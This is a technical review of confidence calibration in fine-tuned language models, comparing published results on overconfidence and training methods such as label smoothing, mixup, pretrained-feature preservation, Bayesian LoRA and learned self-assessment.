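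Chen and colleagues studied this process in T5-base and RoBERTa-base, using hand-written templates. Their datasets were SST-2, MNLI, AG's News and a set of Yahoo questions on ten topics. The MNLI template, for example, contains two sentences, a question about whether the first entails the second, and a blank for "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". They varied task difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model had been pretrained.

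In the under-fitted state they describe, accuracy and confidence both rise. ECE falls when accuracy rises faster and grows when confidence does. In the over-fitted state, accuracy barely changes while confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows steadily.

The over-fitted state is clearest as the number of training steps increases. In runs of up to 4,000 steps on SST-2 and 225,000 on MNLI, confidence kept rising long after accuracy had levelled off.

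The number of training examples ranged from zero to 1,024 per class, or 8,192 on MNLI, with five repetitions at each size. ECE fluctuated, as expected in the under-fitted state. T5's confidence dropped with the first few examples before it rose, whereas RoBERTa's seemed to rise from the start. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference partly to RoBERTa's much higher accuracy with one to four examples per class.

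To vary the number of trainable parameters, they froze the pretrained weights and trained small additions, either adapters or soft prompts. Adapters are narrow layers inserted into the network. Widening them from 1 to 1,024 raised confidence and ECE but did not substantially improve accuracy. Soft prompts are trainable vectors that act as extra input tokens. As the prompts grew from 1 to 50 vectors, accuracy and confidence rose at nearly the same rate, so ECE fell.

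Larger models had lower ECE on tasks where they were also substantially more accurate, as with T5 (up to 3 billion parameters) on SST-2 and MNLI. On the Yahoo questions, where accuracy had plateaued, larger versions of both models had higher ECE. Pretrained models had lower ECE on SST-2 and AG's News than the same networks trained from random weights and simpler classifiers, but almost the same ECE on MNLI and Yahoo. Both larger size and pretraining raised the mean confidence on wrong answers.

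The evidence on task difficulty is harder to interpret. When the input was a string of random words, RoBERTa had a mean confidence of 96.3% after training on SST-2 and 78.5% after training on the Yahoo questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SST-2 being easier. But SST-2 has two labels and Yahoo has ten, so confidence can't drop below 50% on SST-2 or 10% on Yahoo, which may explain some of the difference.

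In a second test, models were trained on DynaSent, a deliberately hard sentiment dataset, and tested on easier reviews. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 17.1% on DynaSent to 12.5% on Amazon food reviews, because accuracy rose more than confidence. T5's ECE was slightly higher on the Amazon reviews than on DynaSent, 8.7% against 8.4%, although the paper describes the decrease as universal. Moving to an easier domain can therefore improve calibration, but does not always do so.

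### How overconfident the fine-tuned models were

The next table shows the results for T5 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. HANS and ANLI use the same sentence-pair task as MNLI. HANS tests whether a model relies on misleading shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with the same words must agree, and ANLI consists of examples people wrote to fool earlier models.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
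|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.50% | 94.85% | 8.35% | 96.53% | 84.12% |
| HANS | 55.06% | 92.36% | 37.30% | 94.04% | 90.30% |
| ANLI | 31.31% | 85.58% | 54.27% | 83.78% | 86.41% |

In each row, ECE exactly equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so all of the measured error is overconfidence, and the choice of 100 bins did not inflate it. Accuracy dropped by 31 points from MNLI to HANS, while confidence dropped by less than three points.

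RoBERTa did slightly worse on MNLI, with 85.90% accuracy and 96.24% mean confidence. The reported ECE of 9.50% is a little too low for these figures, since ECE can't be smaller than the 10.34-point gap between them.

### Poor calibration or poor discrimination?

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "don't learn to become calibrated in training". They cite a rise in ECE in the over-fitted state and a rise in confidence on wrong answers throughout training. The rise in ECE supports the conclusion, but the rise in confidence on wrong answers is weaker evidence because a model that stays perfectly calibrated can show it too.

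Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%. Its accuracy is 70%, and its mean confidence on wrong answers is 57%. After more training, it gives half its answers 98% confidence and the other half 80%, and is still calibrated. Its accuracy is now 89%, and its mean confidence on wrong answers has risen to 82%. Most of the remaining mistakes are answers that a reasonable forecaster would also have rated as likely to be right.

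The soft-prompt results may be a case of this. As the prompts got longer, ECE fell and confidence on wrong answers rose. Chen and colleagues count that rise as overconfidence, but both changes would also appear in a model that was becoming more accurate and better calibrated.

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters predicts users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. Its ECE is only 0.56%, but its mean confidence is 66% on wrong answers and 78% on right ones. These figures imply an accuracy of about 75%. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its high confidence on wrong answers reflects its limited discrimination, meaning its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

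Temperature scaling removes most of T5's ECE on MNLI but leaves it highly confident in its wrong answers. On the harder test sets, HANS and ANLI, its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is 12 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones for MNLI, but only 4 points higher for HANS and 3 points lower for ANLI. Lowering every confidence score on ANLI would reduce the ECE, but users still couldn't tell from the scores which answers to trust.

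### Earlier findings

Earlier work had been more reassuring. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each on a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset. They used conventional fine-tuning, without a template. RoBERTa's results were:

| Task | Familiar test set | Accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
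| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI | 91.2% | 1.9% | MNLI | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora questions | 91.1% | 2.3% | Twitter posts | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | SWAG | 82.5% | 1.8% | HellaSWAG | 41.7% | 11.9% |

A small model without pretraining had an ECE of 40.4% on HellaSWAG, so pretraining seemed to help a great deal there. It helped less on SNLI, where the same model had an ECE of 1.0%, lower than RoBERTa's.

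Desai and Durrett noted that maximum-likelihood training (minimising cross-entropy) sharpens the probabilities around the correct label. The temperatures they fitted show roughly how much. A temperature of 2 means that the scores are twice as large as they should be. The best temperatures ranged from 0.99 to 1.39 on the familiar datasets, where the scores were at most moderately inflated, and from 2.8 to 3.6 on the Twitter posts and HellaSWAG. In the last row of the invented example, where training had tripled the scores, a temperature of 2.7 would restore calibration.

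The ECE on familiar data was about 2% here but over 8% in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Their longer training is a likely reason for the difference. At a batch size of 16, their 225,000 steps on MNLI's 373,067 training examples would amount to almost ten passes through the data, while a later replication of the RoBERTa results used three. But the datasets and the way of reading off the label also differ, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

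T5 was an early example of overconfidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) studied UnifiedQA, a T5 model fine-tuned to generate answers to questions from many datasets. This is close to template-based fine-tuning, since the input includes the answer options and the model's own word probabilities determine which one it chooses. On multiple-choice datasets held out from calibration training, the 3-billion-parameter version had 76.9% accuracy and an ECE of 9.5%, compared with 31.3% and 23.1% for the original T5. Fine-tuning therefore lowered ECE, as it can in the under-fitted state, when accuracy can still rise a lot.

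The 9.5% is lower than the usual definition of ECE would give, because Jiang and colleagues binned every candidate answer, not just the predicted one. The many rejected answers with confidence near zero pull the average down. With four options, a model that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of half its error rate on this measure, or 11.6% at UnifiedQA's accuracy. The reported 9.5% is close to that, and most of the confidences were near 0 or 1.

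The 11-billion-parameter version had a lower ECE, 6.7%, and an accuracy of 81.6%. If ECE had shrunk in proportion to the error rate, it would have been 7.6%, so higher accuracy alone could explain about two thirds of the drop in ECE. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that larger models look better calibrated on tasks where accuracy can still improve.

### Lost pretrained features

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, examined whether the overconfidence was present before fine-tuning. They tested RoBERTa-base on its pretraining task, predicting masked words, and used the probability it gave its top choice from the entire vocabulary as its confidence. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the ECE was 3.89% with 15% of the words masked and 4.30% with half masked. On six other datasets with 15% masked, it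 ranged from 2.68% to 7.52%.

They then fine-tuned the model on the Quora questions, using a new classification layer and no template. During training, mean confidence rose on the Quora questions, the Twitter posts and unrelated passages from WikiText-103. It was highest on the WikiText-103 passages, where it reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. By the end, ECE was 2.44% on the Quora questions and 10.09% on the Twitter posts.

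He et al. attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites features learned in pretraining. When they plotted the model's internal representations, texts from different domains were easy to tell apart before fine-tuning and much harder afterwards. A classifier that represents an encyclopedia article much like a pair of Quora questions has little basis for lowering its confidence.

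This explains why confidence is so high on unfamiliar inputs, which growing scores alone do not. The case that it explains ordinary miscalibration is weaker. A model that is well calibrated on masked words is not necessarily well calibrated on a task it hasn't learned yet, so fine-tuning may not have destroyed any calibration that the classifier would otherwise have had. Methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state generally lowered ECE on unfamiliar data, but many of them fit the training data less closely, which would also limit the growth of the scores. The results also come from a classification layer that starts from random weights. Template-based fine-tuning reuses the pretrained output weights and might preserve more of the pretrained model's calibration, though Chen and colleagues' results on HANS suggest that this is not enough to prevent overconfidence.

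### Newer models

Most models that people fine-tune today have already been instruction-tuned, which affects their calibration before any further fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat message added another 2.7 points to ECE.

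Fine-tuning such a model on labelled examples can make it less overconfident. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, fine-tuned three Qwen3 models to produce the correct answer token, using 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after:

| Test set | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
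|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 29.9 → 7.4 | 21.0 → 8.8 | 16.8 → 6.0 |
| OpenBookQA (not used in training) | 19.0 → 4.6 | 10.7 → 4.8 | 7.2 → 4.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16.2 → 3.5 | 24.3 → 5.3 | 17.3 → 3.9 |
| XSTest (not used in training) | 23.0 → 11.9 | 18.2 → 8.3 | 15.5 → 6.8 |

Higher accuracy can't account for these results. The smallest model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose only from 67.5% to 68.6%, while its ECE fell by more than 22 points. Some of the improvement may instead come from answering directly. Yaldiz and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning first, the final answer token repeats a decision already made and has a probability close to 1.

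Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, report a similar result for Qwen3-4B. After 1,600 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of seven tasks, the model's average ECE fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. Its discrimination, measured by AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one), rose from 0.81 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning on the same data left ECE at 13.5% and AUROC at 0.81.

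One argument is that fine-tuning should improve calibration because the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. This is correct, and it applies to the loss on new data. It is consistent with the invented example at the start of this section, where that loss was also lowest at perfect calibration. Overconfidence sets in when training continues to lower the loss on examples that the model already fits.

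For text generation the evidence is less clear. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests twelve confidence scores on six models, from BART to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, in translation, question answering and mathematics. It measures how well each score ranks outputs by quality, which is discrimination rather than calibration in the sense used here. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This nearly even split may be an artefact, because the analysis may not have reversed the sign of entropy, which is high when confidence is low. That would explain why, for BART on translation, the result is +0.209 for average token probability and −0.208 for average token entropy.

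The over-fitted state still occurs in newer models. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA, dividing the training questions into those the model could already answer and those it could not. With the known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With the unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for the known questions. This is expected from the loss function, because when the model already answers a training question correctly, most of the remaining reduction in loss has to come from higher confidence.

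After ordinary fine-tuning on five question-answering datasets, this model's ECE ranged from 9.5% to 20.5%. It was highest on a version of WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, with only 580 training examples. Accuracy there was 78.0%, so if the whole ECE is overconfidence, mean confidence was 98.5%. With 2,258 training examples, ECE fell to 14.8% and accuracy rose to 84.5%, which implies a mean confidence of 99.3% under the same assumption. The additional data lowered ECE by making the model more accurate, while its confidence remained as extreme as before.

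Leaving out questions the model already knows does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but worsened on OpenBookQA.

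## Training methods that calibrate the fine-tuned model

The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. The simplest way to limit overconfidence during training is therefore to change the loss so that it is lowest at a confidence below 100%.

### Softer labels and confidence penalties

Label smoothing moves a small share σ of the target probability from the correct label to the others. With two labels, the loss on a training example becomes

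loss = −(1 − σ) ln q − σ ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability of the correct label. For σ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at q = 0.9. Some papers instead mix the true label with a uniform distribution, and the same σ then puts the lowest point at 0.95.

A confidence penalty keeps the true label as the target but adds the negative entropy of the label probabilities, which is lowest when all labels are equally probable:

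loss = −ln q + β Σ q_k ln q_k

With two labels and β = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 90%. With β = 0.1, it is lowest at 99.995%, so a weak penalty leaves the optimal confidence close to 100%.

In both methods, the preferred confidence depends on a setting chosen in advance, not on how often the model is right about new inputs. In Chen and colleagues' T5 experiments with label smoothing, mean confidence was 85.5% on MNLI (accuracy 86.2%), 85.8% on Amazon food reviews (accuracy 91.3%) and 84.9% on online comments labelled for toxicity (accuracy 86.3%). ECE fell from 8.35% to 3.41% on MNLI, where accuracy happened to be close to the preferred confidence, but rose from 4.86% to 6.78% on the food reviews, where the model became underconfident.

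Label smoothing also did little to separate the model's confidence on right answers from its confidence on wrong ones. On MNLI, it lowered mean confidence from 97% to 87% on right answers and from 84% to 77% on wrong ones. Temperature scaling did slightly better, with an ECE of 2.75% and mean confidence of 74% on wrong answers.

The choice of σ or β matters a great deal. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, chose the settings that gave the lowest ECE on a development set. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, chose them by classification performance. Both fine-tuned a model with a conventional classification layer on 20 Newsgroups, a set of newsgroup posts on 20 topics, with these ECEs in per cent:

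| Training method | BERT, settings chosen for ECE | RoBERTa, settings chosen for classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.61 | 9.51 |
| Label smoothing | 6.15 | 9.81 |
| Confidence penalty | 6.10 | 9.41 |
| Mixup | 9.02 | 8.72 |

The two experiments used different models, but the choice of settings is a likely reason why label smoothing and the confidence penalty halved ECE in one and had no effect in the other. If so, much of their benefit comes from the labelled development set, which a recalibration method could also use. Using those labels to choose settings takes a lot of computation. Kong and colleagues tried seven values of β with five training runs each, while temperature scaling needs no further training.

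Replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score avoids this search because the Brier loss has no strength to choose. With two labels, its slope is about 25 times smaller than that of cross-entropy at q = 0.99, so it pushes the model much less toward extreme confidence. Kim and colleagues found that the Brier loss lowered RoBERTa's ECE on 20 Newsgroups from 9.5% to 7.1% without reducing accuracy. But its slope is also about 25 times smaller at q = 0.01, where the model is confidently wrong and most needs correcting. This may be why accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.2% to 89.5% when they trained on a tenth of the data.

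### Mixup and artificial examples

Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. It draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and combines both the inputs and their labels:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Sentences can't be averaged directly, so x₁ and x₂ are vectors inside the model, such as word embeddings or the final representation of the text. A blend of 70% of a positive review and 30% of a negative one has a target of 70% positive. The model learns to be less certain about inputs that fall between the classes, whereas label smoothing lowers the correct class's target on every example.

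Kong and colleagues argue that such blends may not resemble realistic text, and they generate artificial examples in two other ways. To make a realistic example, they shift an existing example's embedding very slightly, in the direction that brings its internal features closer to those of a randomly chosen partner. The new label is 90% the original example's and 10% the partner's. To make an unrealistic example, they shift the embedding further, in the direction that most increases the loss, and penalise the model for being confident about the result. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus one term for each kind of artificial example.

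This method had the lowest ECE on five of six datasets. On 20 Newsgroups it reached 4.43%, compared with 8.17% for temperature scaling. On the sixth dataset, the Yahoo questions, the confidence penalty had a slightly lower ECE, at 2.96% compared with 3.42% for this method.

The realistic examples appear to account for most of the calibration improvement on familiar data, partly by acting as a form of label smoothing. If the shift is close to zero, the input is practically unchanged, and the partner's 10% share of the label spreads over all classes as the partners vary. Combined with the ordinary loss, this is equivalent to label smoothing with σ = 0.05. Kong and colleagues' tests fit this reading. With only the realistic examples and the smallest shift, ECE on 20 Newsgroups was 6.35%, almost the same as for label smoothing. A shift a hundred times larger reduced it to 4.43%, so moving the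 input also helps. The unrealistic examples mainly lowered confidence on texts from outside the task, such as film reviews given to the newsgroup classifier.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

He and colleagues attribute overconfidence on unfamiliar text to the loss of pretrained features, so their method makes RoBERTa continue its pretraining task during fine-tuning. Each training step uses labelled examples and a batch of text with some words masked. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the masked words, and the loss penalises the fine-tuned model for predicting them differently:

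loss = −ln q(correct label) + α Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p) + β‖h‖

Here p₀ and p are the original and current probabilities for a masked word, and their KL divergence is zero only when they are identical. Learning to match another model's probabilities is called distillation. The last term discourages large values in the internal representation h, and He and colleagues compare its effect to temperature scaling.

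The masked text can come from the task or from Wikipedia, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. In their main results, He et al. use distillation only on Wikipedia text and train the model to restore the original words when the text comes from the task.

They compared this with several ways of limiting how far fine-tuning can change the model. Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning all freeze the pretrained weights. LoRA adds a small trainable correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to the attention weights, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the input of each attention layer. Pretrained weight decay trains all the weights but penalises their squared distance from the original values. Mixout resets a random selection of weights to those values at every step. The ECEs, in per cent, are averages over five runs, and the second dataset in each pair is the unfamiliar one:

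| Method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
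| Masked words, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia, distilled | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

Freezing the weights does not reliably calibrate a model. Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning all had lower ECE than full fine-tuning on the first four datasets, but two to four times its ECE on SWAG. LoRA and prefix tuning also lost two to four points of accuracy on every familiar dataset.

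The joint objective with Wikipedia text reduced ECE on the Twitter posts from 10.09% to 1.27%. Compared with full fine-tuning, it did not lower accuracy by as much as one point on any of the six datasets. Most of the ECE reduction came from the masked-word task, since the version without distillation reached 2.86%. On HellaSWAG, adding label smoothing lowered ECE further, from 5.23% to 1.62%.

The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because He and colleagues tuned the joint objective on validation data from both the familiar and the unfamiliar datasets, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by accuracy on familiar data alone. Someone without labelled examples from the new domain could not tune the joint objective this way and might see a smaller gain. Mixup, which needs no pretraining text, also did well on unfamiliar data. In figures He and colleagues took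 from an earlier paper, a Mixup variant had an ECE of 3.96% on the Twitter posts and 1.86% on HellaSWAG.

These experiments used a classification layer, but the objective would also suit template-based fine-tuning, where the same output layer fills the template's blank and predicts the masked words. Schick and Schütze's method already includes a masked-word loss, but with a weight of 0.0001, while He et al. used weights between 0.3 and 4.

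### Bayesian LoRA and ensembles

Ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights, although many others would fit a small training set about equally well. Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution over the weights and average the predictions across it. This is impractical for every weight in a large model, but LoRA trains few enough weights to make it feasible, and researchers have applied this approach to Llama-2 since 2023.

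One version uses the Laplace approximation. It trains the LoRA weights as usual, then measures how sharply the loss rises around the trained values. It uses this to build a normal distribution centred on those values, which is wider where the loss is flatter because other values there are nearly as plausible. Another version learns the width of the distribution during training.

The effect on confidence is easiest to see with two labels. Suppose the margin between their scores averages z over the plausible weights, with variance v. The averaged probability is then approximately

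q ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−z / √(1 + πv/8)))

A margin of 4 gives 98% confidence if the estimated variance v is zero, 92% if v is 4 and 77% if v is 25. The square root acts as a temperature that differs for each input, so it can lower confidence specifically on inputs unlike the training data, which a single temperature cannot do. These inputs should have a larger variance, but how well the method works depends on whether the estimate reflects that.

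An older Bayesian method, which treats RoBERTa's attention weights as random, had modest results. In He and colleagues' comparison, its ECE was 2.67% on MNLI, below the 4.06% of full fine-tuning, but 9.42% on the Twitter posts and 9.72% on HellaSWAG. The method differs too much from Bayesian LoRA for these results to be used to predict how Bayesian LoRA performs on Llama-2.

A deep ensemble, a cruder way to average over weights, trains several models separately and averages their probabilities. Kim and colleagues found that this lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 7.42% to 4.88% with a tenth of the SST-2 data. It made almost no difference for Chen and colleagues' T5 on MNLI, 8.28% against 8.35%. Kim and colleagues note that all members start from the same pretrained weights and differ initially only in the new classification layer. Chen and colleagues used template-based fine-tuning, which has no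 such layer, so their members may have been too similar for averaging to help.

### Training a model to judge answers

The methods so far change how confident the classifier is in its labels. Chen and colleagues also tested learned self-assessment, in which a model learns from past right and wrong answers to predict whether a new one is right. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a model on the main task.
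2. Run it on labelled validation examples that it has not trained on.
3. Mark each prediction as right or wrong, and discard some of the right ones so that both groups are equally large.
4. Train a model to predict the mark, and use its probability of "True" as the confidence.

In the extrinsic versions, a separate model judges whether the prediction is correct. E-MLP is a small network that takes the classifier's internal representation as input. E-T5 is a second T5 that takes the original text and the predicted label, followed by a question such as "Is the prediction True or False?" and a blank.

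In the intrinsic versions, the classifier judges its own answers. I-Vanilla learns the main task and then the judging task, I-Iter alternates between them, and I-Simul trains on both at once. I-Vanilla can forget the main task. On the toxicity dataset, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.3%, while the accuracy of I-Iter and I-Simul did not suffer.

The table gives T5's results after training on MNLI, as percentages. Every second column shows mean confidence on correct answers and on incorrect ones.

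| Method | MNLI ECE | Right / wrong | HANS ECE | Right / wrong | ANLI ECE | Right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.35 | 97 / 84 | 37.30 | 94 / 90 | 54.27 | 84 / 86 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.75 | 92 / 74 | 28.93 | 86 / 82 | 44.17 | 73 / 77 |
| Label smoothing | 3.41 | 87 / 77 | 26.80 | 84 / 84 | 47.21 | 76 / 78 |
| E-MLP | 5.52 | 89 / 89 | 32.34 | 87 / 87 | 50.74 | 82 / 82 |
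| E-T5 | 12.24 | 85 / 46 | 35.30 | 81 / 76 | 38.68 | 34 / 45 |
| I-Vanilla | 12.45 | 84 / 43 | 33.38 | 73 / 64 | 38.30 | 35 / 44 |
| I-Iter | 15.49 | 76 / 39 | 28.39 | 78 / 71 | 28.37 | 31 / 40 |
| I-Simul | 17.65 | 83 / 36 | 38.64 | 84 / 75 | 46.06 | 32 / 42 |

On MNLI, all the methods that use T5 as the judge separate right from wrong answers far better than temperature scaling does. Mean confidence is 39 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones for E-T5 and 47 points higher for I-Simul, compared with 17 for temperature scaling. E-MLP gives right and wrong answers almost the same confidence.

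E-T5 does about as well as the intrinsic versions, even though it has no access to the classifier's internal state. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from training on right and wrong answers rather than from any ability of a model to examine itself.

Calibration on MNLI became worse, however. E-T5's mean confidence was 79.4% and its accuracy was 86.5%, which together with the ECE implies that nearly four fifths of its calibration error is underconfidence. The balancing in step 3 is a likely cause. If half the answers in the training set are wrong, a judge learns to give 50% confidence when it has no evidence either way, but in actual use 86.5% of such answers would be right. The standard correction is to add ln(0.865/0.135), or 1.86, to the log-odds. Balancing can't explain all of the underconfidence, because on the food reviews E-T5's mean confidence was 77% on right answers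 and 3% on wrong ones. On an equal mix, that averages 40%, although 50% of the answers would be right.

The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to unfamiliar data. On HANS, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank to 5 to 9 points. On ANLI, the T5 judges were 8 to 11 points more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, a larger reversal than after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that these judges lower their confidence when accuracy drops. E-T5 did so on ANLI, where its mean confidence was 42%, but on HANS its confidence stayed at 79% while accuracy fell to 55%.

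Learned self-assessment needs many labeled examples because its training set is balanced between correct and wrong predictions, so the number of wrong predictions limits its size. MNLI's validation set has 19,635 examples. At 86.5% accuracy, about 2,650 predictions would be wrong, leaving some 5,300 examples after balancing. On the food reviews, Chen and colleagues tried three sizes of training set for the judge. E-T5's mean confidence on wrong answers was 39% with the smallest set, 5% with the middle one and 3% with the largest.

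Cross-validation can save labels by using each one for both training and checking predictions. For example, one could divide the training set into five parts, train a classifier on four, mark its predictions on the fifth as right or wrong, and repeat until every part has been marked. This requires five extra training runs but no separate validation set. The marks come from classifiers trained on less data than the final one, so they may slightly overstate its error rate.

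### Comparing candidate answers in T5

Jiang and colleagues continued training UnifiedQA, the question-answering version of T5, with losses that compare the correct answer with the other candidates. UnifiedQA had learned only to make the correct answer more probable. If s(Y) is the log-probability of the correct answer Y and s(Y′) that of another candidate, the two losses are

softmax loss = −ln [exp s(Y) / Σ exp s(Y′)], summing over all candidates

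margin loss = Σ max(0, τ + s(Y′) − s(Y)), summing over the wrong ones

The softmax loss is the cross-entropy over candidates that template-based fine-tuning uses. The margin loss reaches zero once the correct answer leads every other candidate by τ, and from then on it neither raises nor lowers the model's confidence on that question. With four options and τ = 2, for example, a lead of exactly 2 over each of the other options corresponds to 71% confidence.

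Jiang and colleagues trained on seven multiple-choice datasets and tested on others. The ECEs below, in per cent, count every candidate answer and so run lower than the usual kind:

| Training | 3 billion parameters, held-out datasets | 3 billion, MMLU | 11 billion, held-out datasets | 11 billion, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 9.5 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 17.5 |
| Softmax loss | 6.5 | 16.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
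| Margin loss | 5.7 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case, so the lower ECE reflects better-calibrated confidence. ECE fell much less when the model had to find the answer in a passage, from 11.4% to 11.0% with the softmax loss and to 11.2% with the margin loss.

Jiang and colleagues then added steps that do not change the weights. One step paraphrases each candidate answer by translating it into German and back, then adds up the probabilities of the paraphrases. In their example, "devoted" has a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94, so the probability of a single wording can greatly understate the model's confidence in an answer. Paraphrasing lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on the held-out datasets from 5.7% to 5.1%. Adding a passage from Wikipedia to the question also gave 5.1% but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.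 Decision trees that estimated confidence from features such as entropy and text length gave 5.5%. Combining paraphrases, Wikipedia passages and temperature scaling lowered ECE to 4.4%, with accuracy two points below the original.

### Soft prompts for quantised models

Many people run newer models in quantised form, with each weight stored in, for example, 4 bits to save memory. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4-bit and full-precision versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Quantisation worsened 41 of the 48 measurements.

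Their remedy is a soft prompt of 256 trainable vectors inserted before the embedded text. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the quantised weights frozen. It uses the ordinary next-word loss on examples that contain a question, the correct answer, the model's own answer and a mark for whether that answer was right. They used up to 4,000 examples from each dataset and trained for 50 passes.

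This study measures confidence after the model answers the question, instead of using the probability of a label. Confidence is either the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model has to verify its answer, or a figure that the model generates as text.

The soft prompt improved 38 of the 48 measurements, but half of the measurements use the mean absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), which does not measure calibration properly. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time would score 0.48, but claiming 100% confidence every time would improve its score to 0.40. The other half use the Brier score, which is more informative and improved in 19 of 24 cases.

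The soft prompt's gains probably do not come from repairing the effects of quantisation. For Mistral, quantisation had changed the Brier score by at most 3%, whereas the soft prompt improved it by 26% to 44%. The prompt also made the model better at the task. One quantised Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 55.5% to 71.7%, and higher accuracy can improve the Brier score without better calibration.

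For Mistral on ARC-Challenge, Zhong and colleagues' method beats temperature scaling in seven of the eight comparisons in their table, although they report that it wins on every measure. The exception is the Brier score for stated confidence with one of the two quantisation methods, where their method scored 0.286 and temperature scaling 0.251. Temperature scaling was also a weak baseline. Its Brier scores were about 0.25 and its mean absolute differences about 0.50 throughout, which is what a confidence of 50% for every answer would produce. Mistral was right about 65% of the time, and if that also holds for the answers in this comparison, a constant confidence of 65% would have given a Brier score of 0.23.

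### Labels, training and access to weights

Most of these methods require access to the classifier's weights. E-T5 needs only the input and the predicted label, so it could also be used with a model available only through a commercial API.

| Method | Data beyond the training set | Training | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, confidence penalty, mixup | Labelled development set to choose the strength | One run per setting tried | All weights |
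| Kong and colleagues' artificial examples | Labelled development set if settings need tuning | One run, with two extra gradient calculations per batch | All weights |
| Adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning | Labelled development set for the learning rate | 0.6 to 1 times the time of full fine-tuning | Frozen weights, with gradients |
| Joint masked-word objective | Unlabelled text and a labelled development set | 1.5 to 2 times the time of full fine-tuning | All weights, plus a frozen copy for distillation |
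| Bayesian LoRA with the Laplace approximation | None for the basic method | One LoRA run, then a calculation of the loss curvature | Frozen weights, with gradients |
| Deep ensemble | None | One run per member | All weights |
| E-MLP | Large labelled validation set | Main run plus a small network | Internal representations |
| E-T5 | Large labelled validation set | Main run plus a second T5 | Predicted labels only |
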